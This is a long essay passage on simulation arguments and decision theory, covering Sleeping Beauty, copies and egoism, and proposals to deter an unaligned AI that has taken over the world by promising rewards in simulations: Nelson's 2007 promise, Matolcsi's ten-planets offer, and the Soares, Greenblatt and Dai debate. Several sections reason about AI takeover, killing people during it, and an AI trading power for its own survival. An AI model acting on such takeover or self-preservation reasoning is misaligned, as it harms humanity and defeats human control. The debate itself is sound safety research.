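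Matolcsi goes further and says that a probability is nothing more than how one would bet. He counts even expecting something as a bet, because it means spending time now thinking about what will follow. If he sat and watched the sky after publishing his post, he would waste time in the only branch where what he does next matters. Some of his readers think this leaves something out. One wrote that the argument about expected value may be useful in practice but did not resolve her puzzle about what to expect. Even if she were a historically important person, she wrote, she would not really expect to see anything supernatural. Another objected that how likely something is and which hypothetical bets one should take are different ideas, even when they lead to the same number. In the example above the numbers also differ, since one half is the answer to what will happen and 1 in 1,001 is the answer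 to how to bet. An agent deciding about the estate needs the second answer, but the first is still meaningful.

### Sleeping Beauty and repeated experiences

Matolcsi uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to show that the second kind of answer depends on what the agent values. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair, and others say 1/3, because if researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

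Suppose that at every waking she may bet $1 on heads, for a prize of x dollars. With heads she bets once and wins x, and with tails she bets twice and loses $2. The bet is fair if

½ × x − ½ × 2 = 0

so x = 2. Someone who is willing to risk one dollar to win two is betting as if the probability were 1/3.

Now the prize is a piece of chocolate. At every waking, she chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her implied probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two options. If she thinks eating two chocolates and forgetting one is twice as good as eating one, the random-number option is worth ½ × p + ½ × 2p, and the heads option is worth ½. Setting these equal gives p = 1/3 again.

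But she might think that having the same experience twice, with no memory of the first time, is no better than having it once. After tails, what matters is then whether she gets at least one chocolate, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)². The equation becomes

½ × p + ½ × [1 − (1 − p)²] = ½

which simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, and p = (3 − √5) / 2, or about 0.382. If the second chocolate is worth half as much as the first, p is about 0.354. Matolcsi's own intuition is that two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but not twice as good, so his implied probability is somewhere between 1/3 and 0.382. He gets back to 1/3 if the prize is a new happy planet far away, since a second planet is as good as the first.

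In Sleeping Beauty's case, this disagreement changes the answer by about five percentage points, but with simulations it can matter far more. If the million copies in the estate case all receive the same pleasant hour as their reward, and repeating an identical experience adds nothing, their total gain is 1 unit instead of a million. Running a trillion more copies would not increase it. The gains from small simulations can add up only if the agent thinks duplicates count, or if the simulator gives each copy something different.

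### Egoists and copies

So far, the agent has cared about all its copies. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a puzzle that the user pallas posted on LessWrong, asks what an egoist should do. A woman at a computer can press "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates a thousand exact copies of her. Each copy seems to face the same choice, but pressing its buttons doesn't create anyone.

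| Who is choosing | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each simulated copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each of them cares only about her own payoff, and they all press the same button. Whoever she is, she gets 0.1 more by pressing "sim". But if she is going to press "sim", there are 1,001 of her, and her expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 1,001, or about 0.2. If she is going to press "not sim", no copies exist, so she must be the original and gets 0.9.

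Several readers thought this made "not sim" the better choice, as in Newcomb's problem, where taking only one box is evidence that it holds a fortune. Another compared that choice to destroying the evidence for global warming so that everyone will expect a better climate. Pressing "not sim" gives the woman better news about who she is, but it doesn't improve anyone's payoff. The original gets 0.9 instead of 1, and the copies who would have had 0.2 each never exist.

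An agent that cares about all its copies avoids this difficulty. It compares a total of 1 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 201 with 0.9 and presses "sim". In the estate case, maximizing the total over all copies and maximizing the expectation for one instance led to the same choice because the number of copies was fixed. Here the choice determines the number of copies, so the two can lead to different choices, and an egoist has to decide which of them describes its interests.

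Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for selfish people. He suggests that they reconsider whether they want to be selfish, or at least define their selfishness better. One form of selfishness he finds coherent is an extreme kind of nationalism, in which a person cares about everyone but cares more about those who are more similar to them, so friends come before strangers and copies before friends. Such a person can add up stakes across copies in the usual way.

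Selfishness also tends to make the stakes smaller. Even an egoist should keep an estate worth 10¹² units to it, because one chance in 1,000,001 of that is worth far more than 1 unit. But few selfish agents could get that much out of an estate. If owning it adds only 1,000 units to the agent's life, keeping has an expected value of 0.001 and ceding has an expected value of almost 1. The egoist therefore gives up the estate, and the simulator has captured the agent with a small reward, as Bostrom feared. Stake weighting protects an agent from small rewards only if the agent has a great deal at stake in base reality.

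### Acting as if unsimulated

Matolcsi therefore bets as if he lived in base reality, giving a little weight to simulations that have influence and almost none to the rest, and he treats every decision as a kind of bet. He sometimes calls this the "Reverse Pascal's Wager". Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, however unlikely that is, because so much is at stake. Matolcsi thinks that simulators almost certainly exist, and that they would be much like gods to the people inside. But he thinks people should act as if there are no simulators, because their actions matter far more if that is true. Tomasik quotes an earlier version of this idea from the futurist Michael Vassar, who said that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because his actions matter a lot if he is right.

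In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi promised that his next two posts would explain why he follows this rule. His short defence there is that a large part of a person's impact comes from the version in base reality, whose actions at a crucial time in history have an unfathomably larger effect than those of any one of the many simulated versions. But the threshold above requires comparing that effect with the combined effect of all the simulated versions, and there may be a great many of them.

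His earlier post gives the missing step in a footnote, which says that base realities are much bigger in total than simulated ones. This is because simulators have to run their simulations on part of their own universe. Suppose the people who make a young civilisation's crucial decisions determine what will happen to its whole universe, and mature civilisations later use a billionth of their universes to simulate such decisions. That is enough for the simulated decision-makers to vastly outnumber the real ones, but the simulated ones control, at most, what happens in that billionth. So the assumption that makes an agent almost certain it is in a simulation also limits how much the simulations can matter, however many pieces the simulators divide their computers into.

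This seems to me the best argument for the rule, but it covers only decisions that determine the fate of a universe.

### Helping now or helping later

Most decisions are smaller than that. Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, compares helping people and animals alive today with trying to influence the far future. For example, he compares replacing lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there, with persuading people that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems full of suffering animals. Anyone who thinks that civilisation will spread through space is likely to find influencing the far future astronomically more important, but Tomasik argues that simulations reduce the difference.

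Let E be the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two. Let N, which earlier stood for a number of copies, now be the amount of conscious experience that an average civilisation will later produce with its computers. A fraction F of N goes into detailed simulations of planets whose inhabitants are about to colonise space. If each simulated planet also contains E, there are N × F / E simulated planets for every real one.

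Short-term help works on the real planet and on all the simulated ones, so its total value is E + N × F. Work on the far future achieves something only on the real planet, because simulators will probably not continue a simulation for billions of years. Its value is N × T × D, where T is how much more important a unit of future experience is, and D is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence. The ratio of long-term to short-term value is therefore

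L / S = (T × D) / (E / N + F)

Tomasik's rough estimates are:

- T is 10⁴, because even if only 0.01% of future experience is 10⁸ times as intense as ours, the average is that high.
- D is 10⁻³. He takes off a factor of ten because it is hard to know whether an action will help or harm in the long run, and a factor of a hundred because later generations, or AI systems, may undo it.
- F is 10⁻⁶. He supposes that one part in 10,000 of all future experience is in simulations of the past, and that 1% of those cover the period just before a civilisation spreads into space.

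Without simulations, F is zero. If N / E is 10³⁰, which Tomasik thinks may be too low, the far future is 10³¹ times as important as the short term. If F is 10⁻⁶ instead, the far future is only 10⁷ times as important. A larger N would not raise this figure, because a civilisation with more computing power also runs more simulations. The reduction does not require much confidence in the simulation argument. If there is only a 1% chance that F is 10⁻⁶, and otherwise it is zero, the far future is about 10⁹ times as important.

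Long-term work still comes out well ahead, so somebody choosing between the two causes would make the same choice if they ignored simulations. Changing F alone could not reverse this result, because with Tomasik's values for T and D, long-term work would be ten times as important as short-term help even if civilisations did nothing but simulate their past. Tomasik says that other inputs could reverse it. For example, T might be close to 1 if most future minds are no more intense than ours, and short-term help would then be more important if F were above one in a thousand.

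Someone who acts as if they are unsimulated can still make a serious mistake here. Suppose an action would achieve all the short-term good they could do but sacrifice a billionth of the good they could do for the far future. If they ignore simulations, they will refuse, because a billionth of 10³¹ is 10²² times the short-term good. On Tomasik's figures, the sacrifice is a billionth of 10⁷, or a hundredth of the short-term good, so the action is well worth taking. Tomasik also argues that people's short-term actions may have an astronomical effect once they count all the copies of themselves who act with them. This is his reply to the claim that even a small chance of being unsimulated makes the far future outweigh the short term, because only in the far future can they have an astronomical effect.

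### Experiments that might end the simulation

Following the rule leads to a poor trade-off in Tomasik's example, and to the wrong action outright in a case by the philosopher Preston Greene. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), Greene imagines Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that can run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent an endless chain of simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulation in which Margaret decides to run the program. Margaret would love to see the results, but she knows that if she is already in one of these simulations, running the program will kill her.

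Greene assigns a value of 1 to running the program if Margaret is in base reality and −1 if she is in a simulation. Not running it has a value of 0 in either case. If Margaret acts as if she were unsimulated, she will run it. But her simulated copies have the same reasons and will probably run it too. With a million simulations, the total would be 1 − 1,000,000 = −999,999, so she should not run it.

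Evidential decision theory supports the same conclusion, because running the program would be strong evidence that she is in a simulation. Causal decision theory has more trouble, because it recommends running the program if she thinks the chance that this would kill her is below one half, and that chance depends on what she expects to do. As she becomes more confident that she will run it, she should become more confident that she is in a simulation, which is a reason not to run it. If she instead becomes more confident that she will refrain, she should think it more likely that she is in base reality, which is a reason to run it. Some causal decision theorists think she can never settle on an answer.

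Greene thinks our own civilisation may one day be in a similar position. If simulated people began to run detailed simulations, the original computer would have to run those too. The simulators could prevent this by changing the laws of physics or people's desires inside the simulation, but the results would then be useless for studying real history, so they might shut the simulation down instead. Greene compares this risk with that of switching on the Large Hadron Collider. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that it would destroy the world, they would have needed an extraordinary reason to go ahead.

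For an agent that goes by stakes, the comparison with the collider overstates the loss from termination. A disaster in base reality could destroy the whole future of a universe, while a simulated world loses only the time its simulators would otherwise have kept it running. Greene considers the related objection that termination is less bad because life would go on outside, and replies that life probably also exists elsewhere in our universe and would survive the destruction of Earth. That is true, but it does not make the two losses equal. The case for caution therefore has to rest on the number of simulated worlds that would end together. That number may not need to be very large, because the benefit in base reality is fairly small, since a civilisation can do without simulations of its ancestors.

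If advanced civilisations accept Greene's argument, they will run few such simulations, and we are less likely to be in one. That would reduce the danger for anyone tempted to ignore it, which is the same instability that troubles Margaret.

### Larger universes outside

The argument from resources also assumes that the universes in which the agent might be unsimulated are about as large as the ones that contain the simulators. Matolcsi doubted this shortly before he began treating base reality as dominant. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, from September 2024, he discussed the view that we should assume we are in base reality because we could win a whole universe there, but only a server and perhaps a few planets in a simulation. He did not quite accept this view, because he thought most of the expected value might come from the chance that the simulators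 would give us a tiny slice of their own universe, which could be vastly larger than ours, or even infinite.

By November he had an answer, in the footnote where he also says that base realities are larger overall. If such huge universes exist, deciding well matters even more for an unsimulated inhabitant of one. Suppose there is one universe of size 1 and another of size 10²⁰, and that simulators in the large one use a billionth of it to reward simulated decision-makers. Together, the simulated decision-makers control 10¹¹, while an unsimulated decision-maker in the large universe controls 10²⁰.

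This answer works for an agent that might be that decision-maker. But an agent that sees a universe of size 1 knows that it is not unsimulated in the large one. Either it is the real inhabitant of the small universe, with a stake of 1, or it is one of the simulated copies, whose combined stake is 10¹¹. If both universes exist, it should act as if it were simulated. Simulators could create this situation on purpose. Matolcsi's September post suggests simulating worlds like Earth in which the reachable universe is much smaller than the real one, so that an AI inside will suspect that far more is available outside.

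His later posts rely less on the claim that simulations hardly matter. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last of the 2026 sequence, the weight of a world depends on how much he cares about it. He still thinks an agent can largely ignore situations where it has little impact, such as being in a zoo kept by aliens. But he also gives quite a high weight to influence through simulations and through acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot interact but each act on a prediction of what the other will do. He follows much the same rule as before, because he expects the simulators who matter most to be looking for trading partners. They would want to see a civilisation survive, keep control of its future and acquire resources it could trade with, which a civilisation in base reality should be trying to do anyway.

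If he is right about the simulators, people can act as if they were unsimulated without working out which place matters more. That would not help the agent with the estate, whose simulator wants the opposite of what is best in base reality. The agent would still have to compare the amounts at stake, and a simulator with a large enough universe could offer a reward there worth more than anything the agent could own.

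## Judging an offer of reward outside the simulation

So far, the simulator in the estate case has rewarded its copies inside the simulation. Suppose it now promises each copy a payment in the simulator's own universe for ceding. The threshold is the same as for rewards inside the simulation, so with a million copies and an estate worth 10¹² units, each copy must expect more than a million units. The simulator has to pay every copy, so its total payment exceeds 10¹² units, the full value of the estate to the agent.

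### The price of influence

On those terms, many simulators have no reason to make the offer. Suppose the agent wants paperclips and the simulator wants staples, and each can turn any resources into what it wants at the same steady rate. The agent gives up enough material for 10¹² paperclips, so it demands enough for more than 10¹² in return. The simulator gains enough material for 10¹² staples and gives up more than that. If the two universes count equally, the simulator loses by the exchange. A reader of Matolcsi's post compared this to trading Thneeds, the garment that everybody needs in a Dr. Seuss story. If you give me your Thneed, you lose one, I gain one, and we both spend effort on the exchange.

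An exchange can benefit both sides only if they value things differently. Matolcsi replied to the reader that he wants to keep Earth much more than most AIs want to use it up. Someone with his preferences may gladly give ten empty planets for one with people on it, while a paperclip maximiser would rather have the ten.

The required reward protects the agent less well when the simulator can make what the agent values with far fewer resources than the agent can. If the simulator needs only a thousandth as much, it can obtain the estate by using a thousandth of the resources the estate contains. The agent still gets full value, but nearly all the gain in resources goes to the simulator.

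The agent's values may also be bounded, so that beyond some point it gains little from more resources. An agent that only wants to finish one task may need hardly any of its resources, and will give up the rest for a slightly better chance of finishing.

The last case is worse for the agent. Its decision depends on what it expects to receive, so if it believes a false promise, it gives up 10¹² units for nothing. The instance in base reality never meets the simulator and cannot check whether the simulator rewarded anyone.

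### Rolf Nelson's promise

The proposal that started this discussion targeted an agent with bounded values. In his 2007 message, Rolf Nelson imagined two outcomes for 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do so.

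In 2007, Nelson suggested making a public promise. If a friendly AI came first, the person who made it would later ask the friendly AI to recreate the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs and observations, and run this copy until it was about to decide whether to destroy mankind. If the copy went ahead, they would switch it off before it could finish its calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, they would let it finish by harmless means. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not tell whether it was the original in 2040 or the later copy.

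Suppose that destroying the Earth would raise the original's chance of finishing from 0.95 to 0.999, and that a copy that behaves well also has a 0.95 chance. If p is the AI's credence that it is the copy, it should hold back when

0.95 > (1 − p) × 0.999

which is true if p is above about 0.05. A fairly small suspicion of being the copy is enough, because the planet adds so little to what the AI wants.

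In a second version, Nelson left the terms open. The person would ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best, then act as if they had made it. The rogue AI would have to work out that promise for itself.

Nelson thought the plan would probably fail, but the stakes made it worth attempting. Later that year, he listed six possible obstacles on the blog page that carries *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. It might reason badly and reject the idea. Its makers might build in an axiom that its world is not a simulation, or evolution might produce a similar axiom because acting on it is useful. It might make many simulated copies of itself. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation. Or they might include a refusal to let anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals.

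Nelson called the first four irrational, because AIs in this position would do better on average if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. That is true of an AI that only wants to finish a calculation, but an AI with a universe to gain may have a higher expected value if it acts as if it is unsimulated. Nelson also noticed the similarity to Elga's Dr. Evil, who Elga argued should be deterred by a threat against his duplicate. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion, and Nelson guessed that he would not follow it himself.

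Bostrom later described anthropic capture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, that tests how it treats humans. The argument includes what the paper calls "Rolf Nelson's attack".

### Ten planets for one

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will not give up a planet just to be allowed to finish something. Matolcsi's proposal of September 2024, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, offers it more planets. It has four steps:

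1. A civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, and settles a large part of its universe.
2. It simulates many societies that are about to build such an AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over the world. If computer simulations cannot do this, the civilisation uses real planets surrounded by fake stars.
3. When an AI with other aims seizes power in one of them, the simulators watch what it does.
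4. If it prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, leaves the humans unharmed, and changes its own code so that they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own universe. If not, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

The AI has to change its code before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. It can then colonise the rest of the universe. As it does, it will become more confident that it is in base reality, because simulators are unlikely to simulate so much space, but by then its code will already protect the people on Earth.

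Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give two planets for leaving some humans permanently alive and free, or for scanning everyone's brain and running the copies in a virtual world. He might give another ten for improvements to Earth that both he and its inhabitants liked. The AI would have to guess terms like these, but he thinks this is much like guessing what will earn approval in training, which AIs are good at.

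Suppose the value of planets to the AI is proportional to their number. If p is its credence that it is in a simulation of this kind, complying gains ten planets with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p. It should comply when

10 × p > 1 − p

so p must be more than 1/11. For a reward of R planets, the threshold is 1/(R + 1). Simulations run for other purposes do not count towards p, since nobody in them will reward the AI for sparing humans.

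### Why the number of simulations drops out

The same condition can be worked out by measure, a weighting of worlds that still makes sense if there are infinitely many of them. Let W be the total measure of worlds in which the humans succeed and L the measure of those in which the AI really takes over. If each successful civilisation runs N simulations and pays r planets in each, an AI whose correlated copies all choose alike should comply when

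W × N × r > L × 1

N and r appear only as a product, so the AI's decision depends on the total number of planets that each successful civilisation gives away. In the table below, humans succeed in a tenth of worlds, so L is nine times W.

| Simulations per successful world | Planets paid in each | AI's credence that it is simulated | Planets gained for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
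| 1 | 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 1,111,111 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.99999 | 1,111,111 |

A paperclip maximiser should find the last two offers equally good, although it would think it was probably real under one and almost certainly simulated under the other. Matolcsi agrees that the number of simulations makes no difference to such an AI. He would still run a million of them, because he doubts that the first AI to take over will be an ideal maximiser of expected value, and dividing the same reward into more parts takes almost no extra resources.

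The probability of being in a simulation matters to an AI that only wants to survive, because ten million planets are no better to it than survival. For such an AI, Matolcsi proposed a stronger bargain. If the AI hands over power to a successor that serves humans and protects the old AI, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it keeps power but spares the humans, it has a 50% chance of surviving. If it harms them needlessly, its chance is at most 25%.

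If handing over power in base reality would reduce the AI's chance of survival from 1 to 0.9, its decision depends on p, the probability that it is in a simulation. Its overall chance of survival is (1 − p) × 0.9 + p if it hands over power and (1 − p) + 0.5 × p if it only spares the humans. Handing over power is better if p is more than 1/6. With one simulation per successful world, p is 0.1, so the AI keeps power. With two, p is 2/11, or about 0.18, so it hands power over.

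Matolcsi soon became less hopeful about this version, because an AI that gives up so much for so little would attract offers from many other simulators.

### What a delay would cost

The AI would probably give up more than one planet by sparing the humans. The quickest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable. If so, sparing the humans would delay colonisation, and the AI would lose the distant galaxies that moved out of reach in the meantime.

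Matolcsi takes his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently beyond reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Alien civilisations might also be expanding towards us. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would already have claimed Earth. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in a hundred million of what it could otherwise have by delaying a year.

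That is far more than ten planets, but still a small share of a universe. If successful and unsuccessful worlds have equal measure, the humans who succeed need to give up a little more than 10⁻⁸ of their resources. Matolcsi imagines dividing the universe equally among the eight billion people now alive, in which case the shares of eighty people would be enough. If humans succeed in only a tenth of worlds, it would take the shares of 720 people. If they succeed in one world in a billion, each successful civilisation would have to give up ten times what it owns. If the deal instead required one planet for each unsuccessful world, a successful civilisation could still make it at those odds, since a billion planets is a tiny part of a universe.

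The delay may be shorter than a year. A careful AI would want to think for some time before launching probes it might not be able to control, and it could build its factories on Mars. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the risk to the AI matters more than the delay. While it waits, the humans might build a rival or some other disaster might stop it, so sparing them puts its whole victory at risk. Matolcsi accepts that the offer would not prevent violence during the takeover. An AI that could improve its chance of winning by attacking a major country would give up a few planets of reward for a better chance of a universe. He expects the offer to work only once the AI is secure, when it has little to gain by hunting down everyone in, say, Argentina.

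### Seventy-five lucky events

Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* responds to *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, by Nate Soares (So8res) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had criticised the hope that an AI whose goal is making paperclips would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares first thought that Matolcsi wanted the AI to give up the whole universe. After Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, corrected him, Soares agreed that an offer of this form could be worth accepting. If humans survive in 1/X of reality and give the AI 1/Y of their universe, the AI gains whenever 1/(X × Y) of a universe is more than what it gives up by sparing them.

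Simulations do not appear in that formula, and Soares thinks they add nothing to the proposal, which he sees as ordinary acausal trade between the worlds where humans succeed and the worlds where they fail. Matolcsi had already said that the simulation proposal and acausal trade were basically the same, though he finds simulations easier to reason about.

They disagreed more about the size of X. Soares relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of branches. They might think there is a 20% chance that the problem is easy enough for nearly every branch to solve, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that almost none do. An AI that has really taken over is probably in the hard case, where hardly any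 nearby branches succeed.

In Soares's example, success would have needed 75 even-odds quantum events to go the right way, so the successful branches have 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure, or about 1 part in 4 × 10²². Even if the people in those branches gave everything they had, they could not secure a single star for the people who failed. He chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which their resources become too few to secure one star, not as an estimate.

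Greenblatt and Matolcsi replied that the odds could not be that bad if Soares's own work was worth doing. Greenblatt supposed that Soares was 35 and that the risk of takeover would be one in ten billion higher if he had never been born. Whether a particular person is born can depend on a single quantum event, so one such event 35 years ago could change the odds by 10⁻¹⁰, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. A few events only ten years ago might decide whether Soares loses a week's work to illness. One week of a twenty-year career is about a thousandth of his contribution, which gives a change of 10⁻¹³. Matolcsi added that anyone who thought their whole career could change the odds by only 2⁻⁷⁵ should buy mosquito nets instead.

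Soares answered that people can reasonably work on a problem whose outcome is already fixed if they do not know what that outcome is. He also clarified that the very low odds were meant for people about to die who can already hear the AI's factories coming. If the branches split 50 years ago, 75 quantum events would very likely be enough, because they could change who was born. He guessed that more than 75 would be needed for branches that split today, but said he had not thought about it much.

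Greenblatt's calculation is persuasive about the average over everything Soares considers possible. It does not settle what happens in the hard case, as Greenblatt partly acknowledged, because nearly all of the average comes from possible worlds where the outcome is close. But an AI that doesn't yet know which case it is in should also use the average. An AI with 20% credence in the easy case and 80% in the hard one should comply if each successful civilisation hands over more than four planets in total for each planet the AI gives up.

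Soares's objection therefore applies mainly to an AI that can tell the problem was hard before it has to commit. Matolcsi suggested some ways to prevent this. The simulators could fill their simulations with unusually disorganised civilisations, so that an AI would not conclude much from the incompetence of the humans around it. They could also tamper with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimated the humans' chances. A real AI that reached a low estimate then couldn't trust that estimate. He was unsure whether it would be right to tamper with a mind they had created.

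### Finding the right AI to pay

Branches that split from ours recently contain people who care about saving us in particular, because they are nearly the same people as us, but few of those branches may have succeeded. More of the branches that split long ago may have succeeded, but their people have many more failed civilisations to care about. Soares thinks both groups would struggle to help us.

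Those offering the reward would also have to guess what the AI wanted. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. A reader calculated that if it takes 100 bits to describe an unaligned AI, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible ones, more than any civilisation could simulate.

Matolcsi replied that no civilisation has to reward every kind of AI. If there are K equally likely kinds, each successful civilisation can pick one at random and reward only that kind. Suppose AIs take over in worlds with total measure L and civilisations succeed in worlds with total measure W. Each kind of AI then takes over in L/K and is rewarded in W/K, and K cancels when the AI compares the two. This requires other worlds to exist. If they don't, the simulation version still works if the AI can't tell that it is real, because the simulated AI doesn't need to want the same things as the one outside.

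Soares then questioned whether the successful civilisations could pick from the right set of failed worlds. He compared the problem to a gas that had been squeezed into the corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of its particles now, but very hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, a civilisation might invent convincing failed worlds that exist in hardly any branch, and give nearly all its planets to AIs that never took over anything. Each extra bit of uncertainty would halve the share that reached the AIs that really did take over, and he thought there might easily be a thousand extra bits.

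Soares withdrew this objection after a private exchange about a bet. Matolcsi had persuaded him that the trade works as long as the AI cannot tell which kind of world it is in, even if the simulators' guesses are poor. The simulators could also avoid guessing by finding real aliens in their own universe who were about to build a dangerous AI. At that point, Soares thought, they might as well skip the simulation and buy the aliens directly from the AI. He still expects that if anyone buys humanity's survival this way, it will probably be aliens with their own purposes, and that the result will be strange rather than pleasant.

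Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could insure each other. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing to their AI. If they all agree that any survivor will use a thousandth of its resources to save the others, every planet is safe unless all three fail. Each one's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life might control 1% of reality and use a millionth of its resources in this way. That would come to 10⁻⁸ of a universe, about the same as Matolcsi's upper limit for the loss from a year's delay.

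Soares doubts that the more capable civilisations would join. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour the size of a grapefruit who wants to share an insurance policy with healthy people. Greenblatt answers that everyone has a reason to agree before finding out how capable they are, just as people buy insurance before they fall ill. But the policy is worth much less if the failures are strongly correlated. In the three-planet case, the policy adds nothing to the original 50% if all three planets fail or survive together.

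### Would the winners pay?

All of these calculations assume that civilisations that succeed will keep the promise. Matolcsi wrote that he would put a lot of his own resources into the simulations if he lived to see such a future. He published the proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that people like us make such plans.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, advised Matolcsi not to commit. Shlegeris thought acausal trade might be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands, so people should promise only to consider the argument carefully later, and to run the simulations if it still seemed good. Matolcsi worried that this would not be enough. After a million years of safety, he would no longer be afraid for his friends, and after careful thought he might become a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and sees no point in giving up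 ten planets to save one.

Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, said that people today cannot commit their successors at all. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, a vow the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replied that he was asking for only a hundred-millionth of the money, and that an adult would usually honour a solemn promise of that size. Dai was not convinced, arguing that a hundred-millionth seems trivial to us because extra money soon becomes less useful, but for future utilitarians every planet may be as valuable as the last.

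An AI could allow for some doubt. If the humans pay with probability q, the condition becomes

10 × p × q > 1 − p

One reader suggested that an AI with no idea whether the humans would deliver the reward should set q at one half, which raises the threshold for p from 1/11 to 1/6. If q is 1%, the threshold is about 0.91. The humans can make up for the AI's doubts by offering more planets.

Greenblatt pointed out a problem that a larger offer does not solve. Acausal trade depends on prediction, but the AI has to give up the most during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be able to predict what a distant civilisation would do. The humans who succeed will know this and see that the AI would have acted the same way whether or not they rewarded it. They therefore have no reason to reward it, and the AI may be able to work that out too. Greenblatt thought that a binding commitment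 made in advance might solve the problem, but Dai says nobody can make one.

Humans who wanted to save other worlds might still give the reward without a bargain, but only if they thought those worlds were real. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should do what it would have chosen before it learned which world it was in, so humans who have succeeded should give the reward if they would have agreed to the plan while they were still in danger. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher and critic of the theory, says that he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act on what an earlier self would have wanted.

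DiGiovanni and Dai discussed a well-known case in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him in town. Before the rescue, the traveller wants to be someone who will pay, but once in town they would be better off keeping the money. Dai found it strange that the earlier self would want to overrule a later self who knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni thought the later self simply had different incentives.

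If DiGiovanni is right and the successful humans' world is the only one, those humans have nobody to save and should keep their planets. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, or the universe is large enough, the failed civilisations are as real as the successful ones, and caring about them doesn't require caring about anything imaginary.

Simulations do make a difference to an AI that shares DiGiovanni's outlook. Suppose there is only one real world, and the AI hears that humans in another possible world would have predicted its choice and rewarded it for sparing them. The AI can see that it has taken over, so it knows that those humans do not exist, and it will ignore the offer. If they would have run simulations instead, the AI can no longer be sure that they don't exist. The real world may be the one in which the humans succeeded, and the AI may be in a simulation there, where sparing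 humans would earn it the ten planets. It can accept the offer without caring about any world that isn't real.

Such an AI still has to judge whether the humans would deliver the reward. An agent that goes by expected value gets a fair deal only if its estimate of q is about right, and an AI in base reality will never see a reward that could correct that estimate. It can learn little from a published pledge, because someone who didn't intend to keep it could have written it just as easily. It has to work out what the humans would want once they were safe, and Matolcsi himself worried about that.

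## Handling threats and rival simulators

Elga's Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth, when he receives a threat from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force tells him that it has put a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat the duplicate well. If not, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

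The Force cannot harm the real Dr. Evil, who might reply that he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. Elga answers that Dr. Evil can no longer be sure he is the original. He should think there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate, and his plans are not worth that much risk of torture, so he should surrender.

### Why one half?

Elga supports the figure with another case. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss makes no difference to the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

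1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was the original, it would still be 10%.
3. If he learned that he was either the original after heads or the duplicate after tails, it would again be 10%.

Claims 2 and 3 can both be true only if Al is as likely to be the duplicate as the original when the coin lands tails. Tails has a probability of 0.9, so each of those two possibilities has a probability of 0.45. The probability that the coin landed heads and Al is the original must then be 0.05, which is a tenth of the total probability that he is the original. The remaining 0.05 is the probability that the coin landed heads and he is the duplicate. Al's credence that he is the original is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

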